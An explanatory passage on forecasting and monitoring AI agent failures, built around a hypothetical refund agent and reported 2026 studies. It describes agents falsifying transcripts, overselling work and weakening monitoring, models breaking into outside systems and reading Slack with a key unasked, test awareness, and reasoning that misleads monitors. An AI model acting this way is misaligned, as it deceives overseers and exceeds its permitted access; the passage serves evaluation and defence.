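A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues measured these two effects separately after release. They measured the effect of the simulation by having GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations and comparing the simulated failure rate with the real one. They measured the effect of changed use by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated responses to its own users with its simulated responses to GPT-5.2's users.

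The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT. The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

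Before releasing anything, the retailer can check its simulated environment by having version A regenerate responses in its own past conversations. If A announces a nonexistent refund in 0.2% of the simulated responses but 0.6% of the real ones, the simulation doesn't fully reproduce production, and the forecast for B is probably also too low.

Simulating both versions also helps, because some of the distortion affects both equally. The simulated harassment rates were 34 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 29 for GPT-5.2, about half the real rates of 70 and 56, but the simulation correctly predicted a decrease. Multiplying the GPT-5.2 forecast by the ratio of the real rate to the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 would have given 60, close to the real 56. The same correction would have made some other forecasts worse, so the retailer should test it on past releases before relying on it.

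Changes in the conversations mattered less in this study, but they can still affect a forecast. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, which is a reason to sample the most recent conversations. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to its system prompt. When OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.5, it sampled recent GPT-5.4 traffic and warned that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time. A retailer that forecasts January's failures from November's conversations will have too few conversations about returning Christmas presents in its sample.

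### Simulating the tools

An agent's response may include many tool calls, which makes the environment much harder to reproduce. The team can't let an unreleased agent act on real systems, because it might cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. The team also can't restore every outside system to its state at the time of the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another LLM play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of runs that GPT-5.4 had originally carried out, and a tool simulator based on GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls. The simulator had four aids:

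- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical call, imitate it for a similar one and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands for real
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the real and simulated versions of a turn in random order and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator's prompt against this type of judge over eight rounds, and improved the judge along the way, so a different judge might still find differences. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own runs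 and misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

OpenAI has since used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. While investigating duplicate notifications, for example, Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking. Astra received fewer flags overall, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

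Part of the improvement may not be real, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from a mixture of models, OpenAI gives more weight to a realism test, in which a judge took the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But that test doesn't measure whether Astra suspected a test while it was working. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

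The monitor also depends on the model's recorded reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's failures, just as the judge in the earlier example missed more of version B's false announcements. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use, since outside customers give the model different work.

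### Replaying recorded tool results

It takes fewer resources to give the new model the tool results saved from the old run. Vispute and Kadam (2026) call this mock replay in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their agent investigates faults in computer systems, and each run's record includes the agent's intention at every step, the tool results and the agent's conclusions. To test a new model or prompt, the team runs the agent on the saved results, without touching a live system, and compares its conclusions with the old ones at each step and at the end. Vispute and Kadam have planned a test on 50 incidents but report no results from it.

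The method works only if the new model makes the same calls as the old one. Suppose the old model, A, looked up an order, read the policy and paid the refund, while the new model, B, first checks how many refunds the customer has had this year. A never made that call, so there is no recorded result to return. If the replay returns an error instead, B faces a fault that would not have occurred in real use, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If the replay stops there and the team excludes the run, the remaining runs will be the ones in which B behaved most like A, so the team will underestimate how much has changed. Even if each of B's calls has a 90% chance of matching one of A's, only about 28% of twelve-call runs will finish without a missing result.

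A recorded result can be wrong even when the call matches. If B pays the refund earlier than A did and then looks up the order, the recording will still show the refund as unpaid. B may then pay it again, and the team would count a double payment that the replay caused.

| Source of tool results | Where it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | The new version makes the same calls in the same order | New calls, or actions that should have changed a later result |
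| A model that simulates the tools | New calls whose results it can plausibly invent | Results that depend on facts it doesn't have |
| The real tools on a restored copy of the data | Any call that uses only the copied data | Outside services, such as a card company |

The refund agent does most of its work in a database that the retailer owns, so the best choice is a copy of that database from the time of each conversation. The retailer can simulate the card company's replies, including an occasional failed payment. Recorded results are enough for a narrower question, such as whether B reads a given policy and order correctly, because the retailer can ask for B's conclusion at that point and ignore what it does next.

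### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private ones. The simulation picked the model with the lower failure rate 64% of the time, slightly better than chance. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was 2.5-fold when the grader could see the models' reasoning and 3.1-fold when it couldn't, as would be the case for an outsider, but this difference could be due to chance.

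Public conversations are much less useful for forecasting agent failures. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

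Researchers can also use WildChat to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat conversations, and an OpenAI model judged the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly measure general quality. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

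The retailer would learn little from WildChat, whose conversations involve no refund tools. If it were launching its first agent, its staff's old chats with customers would be a better source of conversation openings, although people may write differently to a machine.

### Failures too rare to forecast

A simulation can't measure a failure that doesn't occur in the sample, however good the environment is. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of failure has to be more common than that to be discovered, because one odd response among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues put the limit for discovery at about 3 in 100,000. That estimate assumes their search finds every kind of failure that appears at least ten times.

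The retailer's limits are much worse. If it simulates responses in 10,000 conversations, a failure must occur in about 3 of every 10,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the retailer paid a stranger once in every 50,000 conversations, the failure would probably not appear in the simulation, though it would happen two or three times a year.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where serious failures are more likely, then correcting for this in the estimate. The retailer could simulate every past request for more than $90 but only one in ten of the others, and count each failure among the others ten times. This gives the retailer more evidence about the spending limit from the same number of simulations, but it doesn't help with failures that arise where nobody expects them. OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for those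 failures and for deliberate attacks.

### One response and a whole night's work

Deployment simulation tests a single response, which may include many tool calls. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring for ordinary chats, but less so for the refund agent's overnight session, which has about 80 customers and 1,000 steps. Small risks add up over a session that long, and they may change during it, as the previous section showed.

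The more serious problem is that the old version, A, wrote the history. To test B at request 60, the simulation gives it a conversation in which A handled the first 59 requests and wrote all the notes. If B's summaries tend to leave out the refund limit, the simulation will not show it, because B works from A's summaries. B may also behave better or worse than usual because it is continuing A's pattern. An agent that spends an hour looking for a way round a restriction, as OpenAI's long-running model did, may take many turns to do anything a grader would flag.

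The retailer can still use the method to forecast how often B will mishandle an ordinary request. In the overnight session, however, the history B works from is made up of its own earlier responses, so the team should run complete simulated nights and compare B's error rate on the last ten requests with the forecast from single responses. If the error rate is clearly higher than the forecast, the team should not apply the forecast to the overnight job.

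## Watching agents in use and turning incidents into tests

Once a version is in service, the retailer can compare its forecasts with what happens. This is harder than scoring a test, because nobody has written down the right result for a real conversation and the staff have time to read only a few. The team has to decide what to keep, which conversations to read, and how much it can infer from those about the rest.

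### What to record

For every session, the retailer should keep the transcript, the version of each part of the agent, and the state of the order before and after. It should also link the session to later events, such as a second message from the same customer, a correction by staff or a disputed card payment. If a customer never receives the $64 that the agent announced, she may write again three weeks later. Without the link, her second message looks like a new request and the first conversation still counts as a success.

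The agent should not be able to alter this record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had reached their answers. The refund agent has no obvious reason to do this, but ordinary bugs can also damage a log. The harness should therefore store its records where the agent's tools can't write, and the team should compare the refunds in its own database with the card company's statements.

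### Signals and their blind spots

The retailer can't read every transcript, so it needs signals that point to the sessions worth reading. Each signal has its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome checks | Announced refunds that don't exist, double payments | Failures that leave the database looking normal, such as a skipped identity check |
| Tool errors | Broken tools, badly formed calls | Valid calls with the wrong content, and tools that fail without reporting an error |
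| User corrections | Misunderstandings that the customer notices | Mistakes in the customer's favour, or ones she discovers weeks later |
| Abandoned runs | Loops, and replies that made the customer give up | The difference between a customer who gave up and one who got her answer and left |
| Cost | Repeated steps, unusually long sessions | Failures that save work, such as not opening the refund policy |
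| Judge flags | Poor explanations, misstated rules | Failures nobody asked the judge to look for, and ones it can't recognise |

*SWE-chat*, a public collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, provides a good example of user corrections. The version described in its abstract has 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab has a measure of the same name, in which a judge reads the developer's next prompt after each answer and decides whether the developer pushed back. Only one system answered each prompt, so we can't tell from the results whether another system would have done better on the same request. Developers also push back only on problems they notice, so one who trusts a false report that the tests passed will move on without correcting it.

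This bias would be stronger for the retailer. A customer who receives $90 instead of $76.50 has little reason to complain, but one who receives $63 probably will. If the team relied on complaints, it would conclude that the agent usually pays too little, even if overpayments were more common.

A change in a signal is often more informative than its level. If 4% of sessions have always contained a tool error, the agent probably corrects most of those errors. A rise to 9% on the day of an update is worth investigating, although the cause could also be a sale or a postal strike that changed what customers ask for.

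### Privacy limits on reading transcripts

A refund conversation can contain a customer's name, address and sometimes details of an illness that delayed a return. The retailer should let only a few trained people read transcripts, log who reads what, and remove details the reader doesn't need. But removing too much can hide the failure. If software blanks out every postcode, a reader can't tell whether the agent accepted the wrong one. If the software instead replaces each postcode with its own code, and uses that code every time the postcode appears, the reader can compare postcodes without seeing them.

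Some customers may not have agreed to let anyone read their conversations. If the team leaves them out, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation, its estimate describes only the people who agreed. If the retailer's privacy terms allow automatic checks on everyone, the team can test whether the two groups differ. If 0.2% of the customers who agreed received a false announcement, compared with 0.6% of the others, the readable transcripts would understate the rate among the others.

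Privacy rules may also require the retailer to delete transcripts after a fixed time, say 90 days. Developers discovered several of the 2026 incidents described below only months after they happened, too late for a company that had already deleted its records to search them. One compromise is to delete the conversation but keep the sequence of tool calls, the amounts and the outcome for longer, without names or free text.

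### Estimating how common a failure is

Suppose version A handles 100,000 sessions over ten months, and the team wants to know how often it misstates the refund policy to a customer. Code can't easily check this, so an LLM judge reads every session that the retailer is allowed to use and flags 1,000. Staff then read a random sample of the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
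|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Sessions read | 200 | 1,000 |
| Real failures found | 60 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 300 | 198 |
| 95% interval | about 240 to 370 | about 24 to 715 |

The team scales each sample up to its whole group, as it did for version B's false announcements. This gives a total of about 500, or 0.5% of sessions. Counting the flagged sessions alone would have given only 300.

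Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sessions, where each failure a reader finds counts as 99 in the estimate. If the staff had happened to find one failure there instead of two, the estimated total would have been about 400, and with three it would have been about 600. The team also can't tell how good its judge is. The judge catches over 90% of all failures if the unflagged sessions contain only 24, but only about 30% if they contain 715.

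Reading more of the flagged sessions would barely help. If the staff instead read 4,000 unflagged sessions and found eight failures, the estimate for that group would stay at 198, but its interval would shrink to about 85 to 390. At two minutes a session, reading the extra 3,000 would take 100 hours. That may be worthwhile for a failure as serious as paying a stranger, but for a misstated policy the team might accept the wide interval and spend the time correcting the agent's instructions.

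The team should sample every week instead of all at once at the end. If all the failures happened in the two weeks after a policy change, an average over ten months would make a short, severe problem look mild and permanent.

### When a sample contains no failures

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* random sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give an empty sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

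(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*

If the retailer reads 3,000 random sessions and finds no refund to a stranger, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows for up to 100 such refunds in 100,000 sessions. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the staff would have to read 30,000 sessions without finding a case.

The rule also assumes that readers recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for 3,000 sessions rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The limit applies only to the version that produced the sessions, so the team has to start counting again when it replaces version A with version B.

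### Transluce's study of coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an LLM judge to measure two kinds of failure in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat and from agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The first failure was overselling, where the agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The second was monitor evasion, where the agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without permission. The study counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

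The LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes the judge's instructions. To find overselling, the judge has to collect the agent's claims, compare each with the tool results and any recorded reasoning, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. An agent that corrects itself three messages later has still oversold its work, because the user may already have acted on the claim.

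The researchers drafted these instructions with Claude Fable and edited them by hand. They tried them on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases the judge called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small human-labelled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol make the strongest case against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements, revised the instructions again and chose Claude Opus 5 as the final judge. These were the rates of severe cases.

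| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore describes only the SWE-chat sessions. Across both sources, each rate is about 1.1%. Neither figure can be applied to coding agents in general, because SWE-chat comes from developers with public projects and the second source is one organisation that studies how agents misbehave. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

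Most of the severe cases are probably real, unless SWE-chat sessions are much harder to judge than Transluce's own. False alarms could account for much of a rate as low as 2%, but the same judge marked almost none of Transluce's sessions as severe, so its false-alarm rate there must have been about 0.1% or less. There is less evidence about the severe cases that the judge missed. Rereading the severe verdicts can't reveal them, and a random set of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind.

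One example in the judge's instructions also shows why a team needs several signals. An agent was supposed to interview the user before planning some work, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty acknowledgement 16 times. The agent invented the answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. A count of tool errors might not have revealed the problem, because each call appeared to succeed. It came to light when the user's next message asked where the answers had come from.

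### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

AI companies also monitor the agents that work on their own systems. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found a number of new vulnerabilities. An earlier three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems had also found several. A low count of flagged sessions is weak evidence of good behaviour until someone has tried to get bad behaviour past the monitor.

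An agent's recorded reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic tested one of its monitors on past incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The monitor would probably have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged far more of the same actions. The retailer could run its judge on a sample of sessions both with and without the agent's reasoning, and read the sessions where the verdicts differ.

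### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Detection delay is the time between a failure and its discovery by the people responsible. The agent can keep doing harm during this time, so a company needs to know how long its delays are and what causes them. In incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, delays ranged from days to months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
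|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters outside systems | January | August | About seven months |
| Three more incidents at Anthropic | The earliest in April | 24 July | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI model accesses Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | Six to eleven weeks |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 21 July | Ten days at most |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its past test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. By 24 July the company had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left one open. Anthropic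 notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

The evidence had been in the transcripts since April, and Anthropic found it within about a day of starting to look. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by testing the connections before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs as they ran, or reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Reading transcripts at random would probably not have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved and a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 12% chance of including one. For failures this rare, a team needs an automatic check on every run, such as an alert for any connection to an address outside the test.

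The first search was also incomplete. The AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that also had internet access and contained the January incident. Anthropic noticed this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this search after it knew what the four looked like.

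OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a similar way. On 18 June, one of its unreleased models accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review incidents from training. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the access, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI says that the model accessed no personal health records. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, it promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and said that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

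METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope. But METR's account shows how hard such an event is to understand from individual transcripts, each of which shows only one agent's part. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on 8 July, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and some of the activity was missing from their data. The retailer would face a much smaller version of this problem, but should still look for patterns across sessions, such as one card that receives refunds for several customers' orders.

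In both reviews, another incident, not routine monitoring, prompted the search. The retailer should search its stored sessions for earlier cases whenever it finds a new failure mode or reads about one at another company. For every incident, it should also record the dates when the failure happened, when someone found it, and when the affected customers heard about it.

The retailer can estimate its detection delay in advance. It handles about 330 sessions a day. If staff read ten random sessions a day, they will reach the first case of a failure that affects one in 200 sessions after 20 days on average, and of one that affects one in 5,000 after 500 days. An automatic check on every session would find the rarer failure on the day it first occurred, after about 15 days on average.

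### From an incident to a test

After an incident, the team will want to know whether the next version would make the same mistake. Suppose the retailer's refund tool times out, although the payment has gone through. The agent tries again, and the customer receives $64 twice. The retailer can turn this incident into a set of tests in six steps.

1. **Preserve the state.** The team saves the transcript, the version of every part of the agent, the tool's replies and a copy of the database from before the session. It does this before anyone corrects the order or changes the tool.
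2. **Reproduce the failure.** It restores that state and runs the same version 20 times. Suppose the agent pays twice in seven of them. If it never does, the test environment may lack something, such as a payment that goes through despite the timeout.
3. **Reduce the case.** The team removes one detail at a time, such as the customer's long order history, and reruns the agent. If the failure still occurs about as often, that detail was unnecessary. Each change needs several trials. With a failure rate of 35%, five runs in a row would avoid the failure 12% of the time by chance, and ten runs about 1% of the time.
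4. **Write the criterion.** The order must end with exactly one refund of $64. The test should not require the agent to call a particular tool first, because it may find another good way to check.
5. **Add variants and a harmless counterpart.** The variants might use a different amount, an error message with different wording, or store credit instead of a card. In the harmless counterpart, the tool times out and no payment has gone through, so the agent should try again. An agent that never retries would pass the original test but fail this one.
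6. **Hold some back.** The engineers use some of the variants while they work on the repair. Someone else keeps the remainder and runs them when the repair is finished.

The first step matters partly because early explanations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that two of the models had been biased in how they read the signs that the systems were real. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. The reruns required the original transcripts.

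The September reruns also show why a single run is poor evidence. One model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. When Anthropic reran the model many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5% of the runs.

Anthropic has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its routine pre-release tests. In one, the model gets a security exercise that it can complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The team also wrote variants about ordinary programming and data work, and found attempts to cross boundaries there too.

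The difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large, but the percentages don't predict how often bad behaviour would occur in real use, because an automated auditor tried to provoke it and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar situations arise. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. They were right in these tests, so the results may not show what the models would do to a real system.

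In a third scenario, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models that Anthropic tested carried out an attack. The test was capable of provoking one, since a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The retailer can do the same kind of check by running each new test on the version that had the incident. If the old version never pays twice in the test, a new version's perfect score isn't evidence that the repair worked.

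The full procedure takes too long to apply to all 500 misstated policies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, and that it wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations. The retailer could likewise record every failure and build tests for the most severe types first.

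### When every test is a past incident

Tests built from incidents are realistic, but a suite with no other tests covers only failures that somebody noticed. In the prevalence example, a suite drawn from flagged sessions would represent 300 of the 500 failures, and the other 200 might have different causes. If the retailer improved the agent until it passed every test, failures that the judge doesn't flag would make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

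Incident reports also never include ordinary requests that go well, so the team has to write the harmless counterparts deliberately. If the retailer has only 40 tests, all based on payments that the agent should not have made, a version that hands every request to staff will pass them all.

The pass rate also stops being a good measure of safety once engineers have worked on the same cases for several months. For example, they may have added an instruction about timeouts that fixes the refund tool but not the store credit tool. The variants held back in step 6 can reveal this, but they become less independent each time engineers adjust the agent after seeing the results. The team should replace some of the variants after every major repair.

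The next serious failure may also look different from past ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate its four incidents, though its tests now cover them. Before 2026 it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within its scope. The retailer therefore still needs tasks written from its refund policy, attacks invented by its staff, and ordinary requests drawn at random from production. To measure how much the suite misses, it can count each month how many of the failures that staff found through random reading resemble a task already in the suite. If only three of the last ten do, the team should write tasks for the other seven before it adds more variants of old incidents.

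## Deciding whether to release, restrict, pause or roll back

The retailer now has to decide what to do with version B. On the 200 tasks, B's pass rate was 4 percentage points below version A's, though the difference could be due to chance. On 100 requests that open with an order number, B skipped the identity check 15 times and A skipped it twice. The retailer can release B to everyone, drop it, or choose one of several options in between.

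### Choices between full release and refusal

| Choice | What it means for the refund agent | Evidence that supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | B talks to customers and prepares refunds, but staff pay them | The severe failures all involve one tool | B promises money that staff then refuse |
| Fewer users | B takes only the kinds of request it handles well | Separate results for each kind of request | The harness sorts a request into the wrong group |
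| Shorter runs | B handles one customer per session instead of 80 | Error rates that rise with the length of the queue | Failures that also occur in short sessions |
| Human approval | An employee approves each payment | A trial in which staff caught planted errors | Staff approve out of habit |
| Gradual rollout | B serves 1% of customers, then 10%, then more | No known severe failure, and monitoring that would notice one | Rare failures stay hidden until late |
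| Rollback | A replaces B | A rehearsed switch back to A | Whatever B has already done |

The restriction has to fit the failure. B's worst known failure is paying refunds to people without checking their identity. Limiting B to 10% of customers would prevent about 90% of those payments. Limiting it to shorter runs would prevent none, because B skips the check even in tasks of a dozen steps. A better restriction is to make the refund tool block any payment unless the customer has passed the identity check in that session.

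Human approval needs its own test. The retailer could slip 20 wrong refunds into the approval queue. If staff reject 18 of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Reviewing 330 requests a day at two minutes each would also take 11 hours of staff time, so the retailer may want to require approval only for refunds above a certain amount.

Developers of large models also restrict who can use a release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its advanced security programme, and gave all of them immediate access to an older model. Vetting reduces the risk that customers will misuse the model more than it reduces the risk that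 the model will make mistakes while working for honest customers.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback stops new failures but doesn't undo the effects of old ones. If B has paid strangers, the money is gone, and if it has emailed customers promising refunds, the customers will expect those refunds. When Anthropic reversed the three changes that had made Claude Code worse, that did not fix code that users had already accepted.

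B may also leave notes that A will read. Agents sometimes continue a predecessor's bad pattern, so the retailer should restore the notes A had before the release or review everything B added. The retailer should also keep a list of the sessions B handled so it can find the affected customers.

The team should rehearse the rollback before releasing B. It can run 50 test sessions with B, switch some of them back to A halfway through, and check that A can finish those conversations. A rollback will also fail if the provider has withdrawn the model that A uses.

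A delay can make some actions reversible. If the retailer holds B's payments for 24 hours, it can cancel any wrong ones it notices in that time. Customers would wait slightly longer for their money, which seems reasonable during the first weeks of a release.

### Writing a release gate

A release gate is a rule that a version must satisfy before it ships or reaches more users. The team sets the rule before seeing the results. Chishti and colleagues propose separate limits for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, including some mandatory ones, produce valid structured data every time and commit no security violations. An improvement in one category can't make up for a failure in another. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. A threshold can cause false alarms if it is too strict or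 hide real declines if it is too loose.

Part of the retailer's gate might look like this.

| Measure | Rule | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without an identity check | None in 100 targeted tasks, and the refund tool blocks them | Fails, with 15 |
| Payments over $100 without approval | None in 100 targeted tasks, and the refund tool blocks them | Fails, because the tool has no block yet |
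| Overall pass rate | Shown to be no more than 3 points below A's | Fails |
| Needless handovers to staff | Shown to be no more than 5 points above A's | Passes |

The payment rules are hard limits, which the retailer reserves for the failures it ranked as most severe. The other rules are tolerances, which allow a small loss. Passing 100 test tasks without a failure is not enough for a hard limit, because the true failure rate could still be 3%. The gate therefore also requires a block in the refund tool.

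Version A, which is already in service, would also fail the identity rule, because it made two unchecked payments in 100 tasks. The retailer should therefore add the block to A. Adding the block to B creates a new version that needs testing, since B may respond badly when the tool refuses a payment.

The retailer should state in the gate who makes the decision. The head of the refunds desk is a better choice than the engineer who built B, because the desk deals with the consequences of a wrong payment. The gate should also cover inconclusive results, for example by requiring more tests or allowing only a restricted release.

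Sometimes the decider will have good reason to make an exception to a rule, but hard limits should have no exceptions. Suppose the provider will withdraw A's model in two weeks, before the team can finish testing B's pass rate. The decider might let B serve customers for 30 days, with staff approving every payment over $50. The record should give the rule that B has not met, the reason for the exception, the temporary protection, the expiry date and the decider's name. If half the releases need exceptions, either the rules are badly chosen or people are ignoring them.

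### "No significant decline" and "no more than 3 points worse"

The exact wording of a tolerance can change whether a release passes. In the task-by-task comparison, the 95% confidence interval for B's change in pass rate ran from −9.5 to +1.5 points. If the gate requires "no significant decline", B passes because the interval includes zero. If the gate requires evidence that B is no more than 3 points worse, the whole interval must lie above −3, so B fails.

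The "no significant decline" rule counts a failure to detect a decline as evidence that there was none, so it is easier to pass with a smaller test. With only 50 tasks and the same share of changed results, B could score 10 points below A and still pass, because the interval for the difference would run from about −21 to +1 points.

Statisticians call the stricter rule a non-inferiority test. If the tasks were representative of real requests, a drop of 3 percentage points would mean 300 more failures in a month of 10,000 requests. The retailer might accept that many extra needless handovers but not that many extra missing refunds.

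The stricter rule also needs a larger suite. A and B had different results on 16% of the tasks. At the same rate of disagreement, the number of tasks needed for an interval of 3 points either side is

0.16 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 680

Even with 680 tasks, B would pass only if it scored at least as well as A, which would happen about half the time if the two were equally good. The team would need about 1,400 tasks to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. It can write fewer tasks if it runs each one several times. If three quarters of the variation comes from differences between trials, as in the earlier example, 270 tasks run five times each are about as informative as 680 run once.

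If B really is 4 points worse, more testing won't help it pass. With 680 tasks, the interval would probably be around −7 to −1, and B would fail under either wording. The retailer should keep A and repair B, unless A's model is about to become unavailable.

With a very large suite, the rules can conflict in the opposite direction. An interval from −1.5 to −0.5 shows a significant decline, but one small enough to accept. But five successive versions could each be 2 points worse than the last and still pass, leaving the agent 10 points worse overall. The team should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

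### How much a gradual rollout can reveal

A gradual rollout limits how many customers encounter a new failure, but it may not reveal a rare one. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 sessions. The retailer handles 10,000 sessions a month, so reaching that number would take three months if B served all customers and two and a half years if it served 10% of them. The table gives the chance of seeing failures of different frequencies at each stage of a rollout.

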